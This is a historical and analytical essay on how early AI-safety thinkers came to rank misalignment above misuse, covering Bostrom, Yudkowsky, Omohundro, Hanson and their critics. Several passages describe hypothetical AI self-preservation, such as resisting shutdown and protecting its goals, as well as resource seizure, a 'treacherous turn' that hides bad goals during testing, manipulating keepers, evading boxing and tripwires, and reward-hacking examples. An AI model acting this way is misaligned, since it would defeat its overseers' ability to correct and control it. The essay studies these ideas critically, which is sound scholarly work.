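Bostrom gave a fuller argument for that priority a year later. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what looks like a case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. He took an estimate that advanced engineers could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then:

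10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Bostrom calculated that if each simulated person lives for about a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, or roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. For readers who doubted that simulated people count, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

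Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of advancing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. Even a very long delay would therefore lose only a small fraction of the future, whereas an existential disaster would destroy nearly all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

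He did not write out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that the good future would last a billion years and that every year of it is worth the same. A delay of ten million years uses up one per cent of it. Removing a one per cent risk of losing the whole future gains one per cent of it, so the two are equal. More generally, let T be the length of the future, d the delay, and p the chance of reaching that future without any extra precautions. A delay that raises the chance by one percentage point breaks even when:

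(p + 0.01) × (T − d) = p × T

which gives d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01). If T is a billion years and p is 0.99, then d is 10 million years. In 2002 Bostrom had thought it misguided to put the total existential risk below 25 per cent. If p is accordingly 0.75, d rises to about 13 million years. A longer future increases it further.

The result depends on assumptions about value as well as on astronomy. Future lives must be worth living, and a person's happiness must not count for less because many others are happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold if these conditions were relaxed somewhat, including with some discounting of the future. But a constant discount rate of one per cent a year is enough to overturn his comparison of risk with delay. Each year of delay then reduces the future's value by about one per cent, so cutting risk by one percentage point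 justifies a delay of only about one year.

The argument also counts it as a loss if people who could have existed never do. Many philosophers reject this, including some utilitarians. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson's remark that utilitarians favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Bostrom worked through a version of the argument for readers who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. He thought this enormous loss was comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several.

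He then added the transhumanist premise that some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the settlement of space, and he thought it unwise to give this a probability below about one per cent. They might then live for billions of years, so the stakes for existing people become astronomical again. But they have to stay alive until the technology arrives, which is a reason to develop it quickly. Someone who cares only about existing people must therefore weigh the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe against the certainty that many will die of old age while they wait.

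Techno-optimists could therefore agree about what technology would bring and still disagree about whether to hurry. They had an overwhelming reason to put safety first if they counted all possible future people, but a strong reason to accept some danger if they counted only the living. The early safety community largely took the first view. Bloom and colleagues trace LessWrong's focus on existential risk to this paper.

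### The 2008 survey

The arithmetic cannot show which danger to prioritize without probabilities, and for those Bostrom had relied on his own judgement. In July 2008 he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković held a conference in Oxford for some of the contributors to their new book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, according to IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008). Both men belonged to IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which was a think tank. The speakers included Yudkowsky and a particle physicist, so not all the participants came from transhumanist circles.

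Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that they circulated there. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers for the five dangers that respondents thought likeliest to cause extinction:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
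|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median for the total risk of extinction was 19 per cent. AI now ranked equal with nanotechnology weapons. It was also the only danger on the questionnaire whose median was no lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. If so, they were picturing something like the "bang" in Bostrom's paper and thought AI disasters of intermediate size unlikely.

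These numbers are weak evidence about the actual risks. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people they asked or how many answered. They left out blank responses, although some of those may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and named several likely biases, including a tendency to give a higher total when a question lists possible causes separately. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, add that people surveyed at a conference may influence one another. Averaging guesses cancels out errors only if the guesses are independent. The survey is more useful as a record of what people at this meeting believed, but even then the missing number of respondents is a serious gap.

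The questionnaire did not list tyranny, but several respondents added a totalitarian world government when Sandberg and Bostrom invited them to name other risks. In an interview for EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom also placed despotism high among the potential catastrophes of the near to medium term, along with nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Although Bostrom and these respondents had the risk in mind, the survey produced no probability for it to compare with the 5 per cent for AI.

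### The dispute over the ideal

The most detailed criticism of the definition came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk had grown up around a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. They used "strong longtermism" to mean giving overwhelming weight to the far future.

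Cremer and Kemp objected that Bostrom's definition makes sense only to someone who accepts this ideal. They asked readers to compare a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes under this definition, and Cremer and Kemp expected most people to find it strange to put them in the same category.

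To show that the ideal was unusual, Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cited a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. Of the 760 respondents, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures describe the association's members, but not how many other people would share their hopes, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledged nobody knew. They also granted that an unpopular ideal may be correct, but argued that a small group should not rely on it alone when deciding which risks everyone else must run.

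Later definitions tried to avoid the problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential" and left people to work out what that potential was once they were safe. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to a potential without some idea of what it is. For example, Ord counted a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but they saw no reason for someone who valued virtue or equality above technology to agree.

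The obvious defence of the definition is that extinction is bad on most moral views, as Cremer and Kemp accepted. Even someone who gives no weight to possible future people can object to the suffering and early deaths of people who already exist. This defence works for the bangs, which Bostrom considered far likelier than the crunches. A misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone and a terrorist with nanotechnology would both be on the list whatever one thinks of posthumanity, so transhumanist values cannot fully explain why either danger attracted attention.

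Those values probably had more influence on the choice of remedies. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers on existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology but seldom proposed stopping AI. They had found no convincing argument for the difference, though a ban on AI may be harder to enforce. They suggested that researchers wanted AI because their picture of a good future depended on it, and had no such attachment to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This fits Bostrom's advice in 2002 to get superintelligence early. Their explanation is an inference about motives, however, and Bostrom had also given a practical reason, that a technology with great commercial potential is probably impossible to ban.

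Cremer and Kemp also questioned the line between endurable and terminal disasters. Drawing it requires knowing which catastrophes humanity would recover from, and they doubted that anyone knows this. A smaller disaster might leave a society less able to survive the next. Bostrom had counted nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure that people would survive it, and a critic could argue that the same uncertainty justifies including some of the harms he called endurable.

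They recommended studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth wanting. Some researchers now use "existential risk" in a narrower sense. The review *Extinction of the human species*, for instance, applies the term only to scenarios that could end in extinction. The narrower sense avoids the disputed ideal, but it also excludes a small group ruling forever through a superintelligence, since the people it rules would stay alive. Bostrom could count that scenario as an existential risk only because his definition included an opinion about what the future should be like.

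## Why did wrong goals come to outrank malicious users?

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence, and in 2008 the median answers at the Oxford conference still put nanotechnology weapons level with AI as a cause of extinction. By 2014 the early safety community was concentrating on misalignment, and malicious users had only a small place in what it wrote about AI. The reason was an argument about superintelligence that members of the community put together between about 2001 and 2014. It has five premises:

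- An AI that can improve itself will become vastly more capable in a short time.
- The first system to do so will gain a lead that nobody can overcome.
- A system's intelligence does not determine its goals.
- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to keep itself running.
- Nobody yet knows how to specify goals that would be safe for people.

If all five are true, the first superintelligence will probably destroy humanity, whether philanthropists or criminals build it. So who builds it matters little until someone can make it pursue the goals its builders intend.

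Yudkowsky set out much of this in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book that Bostrom and Ćirković published in 2008. He began by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would destroy the world on purpose, he argued, but he found it very worrying that someone might do it by mistake, like a person pressing a button they confidently believe is harmless. A well-meaning but overconfident programmer could therefore cause a catastrophe that few malicious users would want. This comparison works only for global disasters, since plenty of people would use an AI to rob a bank or kill a rival. But the definition of existential risk had already excluded nearly all such crimes.

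### Speed and the decisive lead

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that self-improving machines would speed up their own progress, but he did not say how fast. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he described how the team withdrew a control rod a little at a time. Fermi then ordered it out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would climb without levelling off.

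A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If k is 0.99, a million splitting atoms lead to only about 43 after a thousand generations. If k is 1.01, they lead to about 21 billion. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Below it, each improvement an AI made to itself would lead to less than one more of the same size, so progress would depend on the programmers. Above it, the system would keep improving without them. Researchers might therefore see slow, steady progress until shortly before a huge jump. The analogy shows that a smooth process can have a sudden result, but not that AI has such a threshold. Fermi could measure how close his pile was to the threshold, but nobody had an equivalent measurement for AI.

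In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Singularity Institute's case, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that an AI might find the easiest improvements first and then slow down, but they still expected it to improve quickly. If software was the main obstacle, computers might be plentiful by the time someone wrote the right program, and many copies could run at once. They also suggested that humans were possibly the "dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization", which would leave a lot of room for intelligence above human level.

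A very capable program still needs some way to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and works out how proteins fold. It orders custom-made molecules from laboratories that deliver by courier, and uses them to build the first crude nanotechnology. He guessed this might take a week, which would give the AI nearly 20,000 years of thinking time. In 2000 he had wanted AI to protect people from nanotechnology, but he now saw nanotechnology as one of the tools a hostile AI might use against them.

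He admitted that this was only the best route he could think of, and he expected a smarter mind to find a better one. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to test, because a chemist who proved that this route would fail would not have ruled out the others.

### Intelligence without kindness

Yudkowsky's hopes in the 1990s rested on the belief that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It states that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. He noted the similarity to David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

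Many philosophers reject Hume's theory and think that a fully rational being would respond to moral facts. Bostrom tried to make his argument independent of that dispute. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to happen on Tuesdays. A machine could likewise lack whatever makes people respond to morality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

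The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom stated in a footnote that it does not address how easy any of them would be to build. It therefore gives no probability that a real system will have bad goals. For that he relied on a separate claim, that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. This claim is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code.

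In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that even an AI that counts sand would not be harmless. He described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play while unplugged. It has a reason to break into other people's computers, because more computing power would improve its play. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed it. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

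Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, spending money on each trip and ending up no better off. According to the theorem, an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it were maximizing a single score, called a utility function. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to notice and remove its inconsistencies until it consistently maximized whatever it valued. Bostrom was less sure about this step. He pointed out that an agent has little to gain from fixing all its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

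Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. He listed these intermediate goals as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

His paperclip example combines this with the orthogonality thesis. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview for Oxford University Press, he described a superintelligence that seeks to maximize the number of paperclips. It has a reason to eliminate people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could use the atoms in their bodies to make more. The system doesn't need to hate people, and its owner may have wanted only a productive factory. One reader commented that no superintelligence would have such a silly goal, but according to the orthogonality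 thesis, one could.

Limiting the number of paperclips does not clearly help. Bostrom considered a system whose goal is to make exactly 32. It can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check again. This happens only if checking uses up nothing it values and it has nothing better to do. He also warned that a system with equally powerful rivals has less reason to acquire resources without limit, because others may already hold them or make them too hard to take. His most alarming conclusions therefore depended on one system having a decisive lead.

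### The difficulty of aiming

Yudkowsky divided the ways of failing to build a Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the code works as they intended, but they chose the wrong thing for it to do. As an example of the second, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in the 2010 summary that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might instead learn values by observing and questioning people. It could then do what people would ask for if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea Yudkowsky had developed under the name coherent extrapolated volition.

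He also thought that AI researchers were perfecting the wrong tools. Neural networks are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their output is right, and nobody can easily tell from those numbers what goal a program has. In the 2006 chapter, he feared that researchers would end up with powerful techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought all these premises together. In his review, Brundage (2015) divides the book into the paths to superintelligence, the dangers and the strategies for dealing with them. The reviewer in *Machine Smart*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that most of the book was speculation about an AI's purposes and how people might influence them.

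In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that has to please its sponsor finds that the surest method is to alter him until he grins permanently. If the AI is still weak, it may hide this plan and behave well until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals, since a system with bad goals would have a reason to behave the same way.

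If nobody can specify good goals, an obvious alternative is to control a system whatever its goals are. Bostrom considered several ways to do this and saw a problem with each. Builders could seal the AI off from the world, but they would have to read its answers, which it might use to manipulate them. They could limit its abilities, but an AI weak enough to be safe might also be useless, and someone else would build a stronger one. They could set traps that shut it down if it misbehaves, but a superintelligence might find a way round any trap people devised.

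One of his schemes was to reward the AI with secret number sequences that it valued for their own sake. The first might be worth 99 per cent of everything it could ever gain, the second 99 per cent of what was left, and so on. The AI would then have little reason to risk the next reward for a distant rebellion. But it might not trust people to deliver the rewards, and they would need to be able to tell whether its work was in their interest. He recommended some of these methods as temporary precautions during development, but none removed the need to give the system good goals.

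### Aiming before ownership

Some simple arithmetic shows how these premises pushed malicious users down the list. Let V be the value of the future if good people control a superintelligence that does what they intend. Suppose that worse people would make the future worth only half as much, and that a superintelligence nobody can aim leaves nothing of value. Let q be the chance that builders can aim the system. Replacing the worse controllers with the better ones then gains:

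q × V/2

The gain is multiplied by q because the controllers' intentions make no difference if the system ignores them. Making certain that the better controllers can aim the system gains:

(1 − q) × V

| Chance that builders can aim the system (q) | Gain from better controllers | Gain from certain aim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025V | 0.95V |
| 0.9 | 0.45V | 0.10V |

These numbers are made up, only to show how the ranking can reverse. The two gains are equal when q is two-thirds. If bad controllers would make the future worthless instead of halving its value, the gains are equal when q is one-half. Yudkowsky thought almost all designs would be fatal, so his q was very low, and on that assumption he was right to work on aiming first. But each advance in aiming raises q, which makes it more important who controls the system, and also helps malicious builders make weapons that work.

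The arithmetic leaves out AI systems that are too weak to decide the future. A swindler can profit from software that works only one time in ten, and misuse of weak systems can do great harm long before anyone knows how to aim a superintelligence. The early safety community rarely discussed such misuse. The 2010 summary lists research on stable goals, simulated brains, the growth of AI and better institutions, and it mentions the danger that careless developers might win an arms race, but it does not mention people who direct a working AI to do harm.

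### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson thought the premises about speed and the decisive lead were wrong. He and Yudkowsky argued about them on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. The institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means a very rapid takeoff.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter and dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, then described the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But the team did not become radically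 more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ideas, and that those insights usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. In his account, the winner of a technological race pulls further ahead if success depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier, while rivals stay closer together if they buy from one another, share standards or can copy one another's work. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily, and this seemed to him a good sign for the future.

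Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's conditions and added others, stressing recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team without improving their brains, but an AI that rewrites itself improves the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky's preferred precedent was the human brain, which let one species overtake all the others. He also pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and keep rivals out of them, whereas many people can use the same good design at once.

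Hanson and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "friendly". Hanson had first used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson changed his wording, but the misunderstanding reflected different worries. Hanson had asked how to prevent anyone from getting too far ahead, while Yudkowsky thought someone probably would and asked what goals the winner would have.

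If Hanson was right, many AI systems will have similar abilities, and one with the wrong goals will be more like a badly run company than a conqueror, because rivals, customers and courts can limit the damage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a similar comparison with a rich charitable foundation, which has to obey the law whatever its purpose is because the state can fine it or close it down, but he added that such sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a decisive lead. If people can correct many wrong goals after the system is in use, as Hanson's view implies, more of the danger comes from what owners and users choose to do, so misuse and the distribution of power deserve much higher priority. But if Yudkowsky was right, there is no second attempt, and getting the first system's goals right takes priority over everything else.

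Yudkowsky argued in the 2006 chapter that people should prepare for a sudden jump even without being certain it would come. If none came, their technical work would still be useful, whereas a plan that relied on slow growth would be fatal if growth were fast. This is a good reason for some people to work on the sudden case, but a weaker reason for nearly everyone in a small field to do so, because it leaves them less time to work on misuse. He later asked for more exact theories, proposing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that each side write down how much extra ability it expected from reinvesting a given amount of intelligence, so that others could compare its theory with history.

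### The premises after 2014

The mathematics of takeoff has since become more careful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the fact that developers increasingly use AI in AI research, and stresses how long each cycle of this feedback loop takes. Growth can become infinite on a particular date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky assumed this in his 1996 essay, with doublings that took two years, then one year, then six months. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take just under four years, and after that there would be one every month. Speed would never become infinite, but it would still multiply about 4,000-fold each year. This limit rules out the most extreme version of fast takeoff but still allows versions fast enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

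The evidence on a decisive lead is mixed. Several companies have built models of similar ability within months of one another, much as Hanson expected. But none of them has yet handed all its research over to AI, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen then.

Instrumental convergence has attracted more criticism from philosophers. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its programmers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to resist a human. This argument holds for ordinary chess programs but not for a system that can write code and send messages, because such a system can take actions that affect its own operation.

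The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a broader objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will actually pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To establish the third claim, someone has to show that an AI would care so little about everything else that it would accept humanity's ruin in order to gain power. He thinks the leading arguments do not show this.

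Some researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 99 others available. If someone ranks the hundred outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on 99 times out of 100. However, developers do not choose goals at random, so this does not give the probability that a trained system will resist being shut down. A preference for staying on is also not the same as a preference for ruling the world.

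Thorstad also doubts that aiming an AI at the right goal is as hard as Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought. He accepts that training goes wrong. One simulated agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But these were simple systems, and he thinks that errors become rarer and smaller as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 chatbot, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

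This is good evidence against the idea that a machine will take every instruction literally because it doesn't know what people value. Modern language models learn a great deal about human values from text, without anyone writing those values out in code. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a system will act well. Orthogonality was always a claim about motives, and a system can describe the right action without being disposed to take it. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question also tells us little about what a newer model would do during a long task with real tools. Thorstad himself grants that bad goals are hard to detect and that a system might have reason to hide them. In September 2025 Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, and the summary of their conversation still said that nobody knew how to specify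 the values of superintelligent systems.

Even people who expect a fast takeoff no longer have to rank misalignment alone as the top risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and new weapons, alongside takeover by AI. This fits the arithmetic above, because anyone who thinks builders have a reasonable chance of giving the system the goals they intend also has to take seriously the risk that its owners will misuse it.

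### What the premises owed to the extropians

Someone with no interest in living forever could accept orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying goals. The extropians contributed very little to orthogonality. The idea comes from Hume, and the strongest resistance to it within the community came from Yudkowsky's own faith that a superintelligence would be good. Instrumental convergence came mostly from economics, although Bostrom's version of unlimited acquisition relied on self-copying spacecraft that settle the universe, a future extropians had hoped for. The difficulty of specifying goals is familiar to anyone who has written a computer program or a contract.

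The premises about speed and a decisive lead have closer ties to the mailing list. Good was not an extropian, but Vinge's retelling of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion made it a standard topic there. Drexler's nanotechnology was the quickest proposed way for a clever program to gain control of the physical world. Yudkowsky's Plan of 2000 had already relied on a single powerful mind to rescue humanity, and he later feared that such a mind would take over with the wrong goals. Extropian culture made these ideas familiar without making everyone believe them. More and Hanson had both rejected the predicted speed in 1998.

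Members of the community also assumed that someone was going to build a superintelligence, though they seldom listed this as a premise. The choice between working on what it aims at and working on who owns it arises only if that assumption holds. Vinge thought in 1993 that competition made superintelligence unavoidable. In its 2010 summary, the Singularity Institute doubted for the same reason that a restrictive treaty would work, and added that the benefits of AI would tempt countries to break it. When Oxford University Press asked Bostrom whether people should stop building AI, he called the question "somewhat idle", because he saw no prospect that they would.

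## What did the founders say about governments and control of AI?

The Singularity Institute opposed government supervision of the people building superintelligence, although such supervision is compatible with believing that superintelligence is inevitable. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the SL4 mailing list that the institute was making a fundamental error, because corporations and governments would own the most powerful AI and give it their own values. Yudkowsky answered that Congress would make matters worse and that Hibbard's own design for safe AI would kill everyone. Hibbard turned out to be largely right about who would own the most powerful AI, though Yudkowsky had found a real flaw in his design.

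### Regulation as an obstacle

Yudkowsky was hostile to regulation before the institute existed. In the Plan of January 2000, he told readers to prepare to "move against attempts to regulate the development of AI", and to evade any rules that passed. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, but that some milder laws could force the programmers to move to Australia or, if necessary, China, so they should keep copies of their work in several countries. If a ban did come, volunteers could continue anonymously and encrypt what they sent. On the safest path he could imagine, politicians did not interfere and hardly anyone outside a minority of technology enthusiasts heard about the Singularity, but he doubted this was possible. He acknowledged the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it somewhat moot because everyone would find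 out eventually.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the Principles, where he traced his movement's descent from "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" and libertarian science fiction. Anarchocapitalists want private firms and voluntary agreements to replace the state. He granted that an intellectual heritage is not an argument, and went on to give several arguments. He argued that if the democracies banned a dangerous technology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He also argued that people who feared one technology and loved another would waste their strength sabotaging each other. Finally, he argued that fear of technology spreads, so anyone who campaigned for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI too.

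These views led him to publicly oppose regulating nanotechnology, even though he believed it would inevitably cause a short war across the whole planet. He did favour stopping the spread of nanotechnological weapons after someone had developed them. This is one of the clearest cases of extropian politics limiting the remedies that a founder would consider.

In the same text he denied that the first group to develop the key technology would rule everyone else. He compared the Singularity to a tidal wave washing across a pond, with forces so large that they would affect everyone alike, whatever their ideology. The comparison fails if a group can choose a superintelligence's goals, because the superintelligence's power then makes that group's ideology matter more. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a group gaining this kind of control.

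### Joy's proposal to give up the technology

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for a much stronger political response in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but the new technologies would put mass destruction "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check compliance, as they do for some weapons treaties, and scientists would follow a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

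Joy also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people. Kaczynski imagined a future in which people keep control of intelligent machines, but a tiny elite owns the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called Joy's essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had focused on this quotation when his main concern was destructive self-replication. So even the best-known appeal for political control of these technologies was mostly about misuse and accidents, and mentioned rule by an elite only briefly.

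Critics attacked Joy's essay for several reasons. Brown and Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. They argued that both groups had looked only at the technology and overlooked how people and institutions change its course. Max More's reply on the Extropy Institute's website, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject.

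In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we", because saying that "we" must give up a technology assumes "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". As a test case, he asked to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons first, since they have few or no civilian uses. Meanwhile, he argued, improving computers would bring AI within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller factions, and finally a lone programmer in a basement.

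This is a strong objection to a permanent, universal ban, but a weaker one to a delay. The nuclear example also supports the other side. Governments have not abolished nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them, partly because of treaties and inspections.

### Trust in the best researchers

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains the institute's fullest case against regulation. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to work out how to make AI Friendly. He argued that a review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and even then it would impose its ideas on all the better projects. He expected a legislature to choose whatever sounded safest, such as an unbreakable command never to harm people.

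Yudkowsky also thought that no court could check whether a project had obeyed a good law. He compared such a law to one requiring "modular" software, meaning code built from self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't grasp the idea can only write code that looks modular. Likewise, an inspector might confirm that an AI had certain features without learning whether its designers had understood them. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge the work.

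Other passages in the book weaken this trust in the best researchers. He expected cheaper computing to reduce the talent needed to build an AI but not the talent needed to make one Friendly, so eventually people who could not make an AI safe would be able to build one. He thought that if funding came to matter more than intelligence, safety would depend on how widely a good theory had spread. If computing became so plentiful that careless projects could overtake careful ones, humanity might survive ten leading competitors but not a hundred. His case against regulation therefore depended on talent remaining scarcer than money and computing power.

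He also argued that people fear concentrated power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a designed mind would lack that tendency. He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not acquire as much power as possible. He guessed that it would become a "Sysop", an operating system for the whole solar system that would stop people from harming one another and otherwise leave them alone. It might offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system, with no more for the rich, because their money would make no difference to it.

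Yudkowsky thought a single Friendly superintelligence in power would be safer than many independent powers. If every community had its own superintelligence, he argued, sooner or later one of them would attack the rest, or would torture people behind defences that nobody could break. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. He expected power to become concentrated and welcomed it, provided that a Friendly machine held the power and no person did.

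### Hibbard's forecast

Hibbard thought this plan left out the people who would pay for the machine. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he accepted that individual researchers would have the important ideas and that many of them would want to help humanity. But he argued that wealthy organizations would get those ideas, since they could read or buy them, and governments could seize them. He expected the most powerful systems to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. He thought the dangerous ones would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

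Hibbard expected corporations to give their AI the goal of profit, and governments to give theirs the goal of political and military power. He thought only a public movement, acting through elected government, could force them to protect everyone. He compared the rules he wanted to those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a rich owner could interpret them to suit itself.

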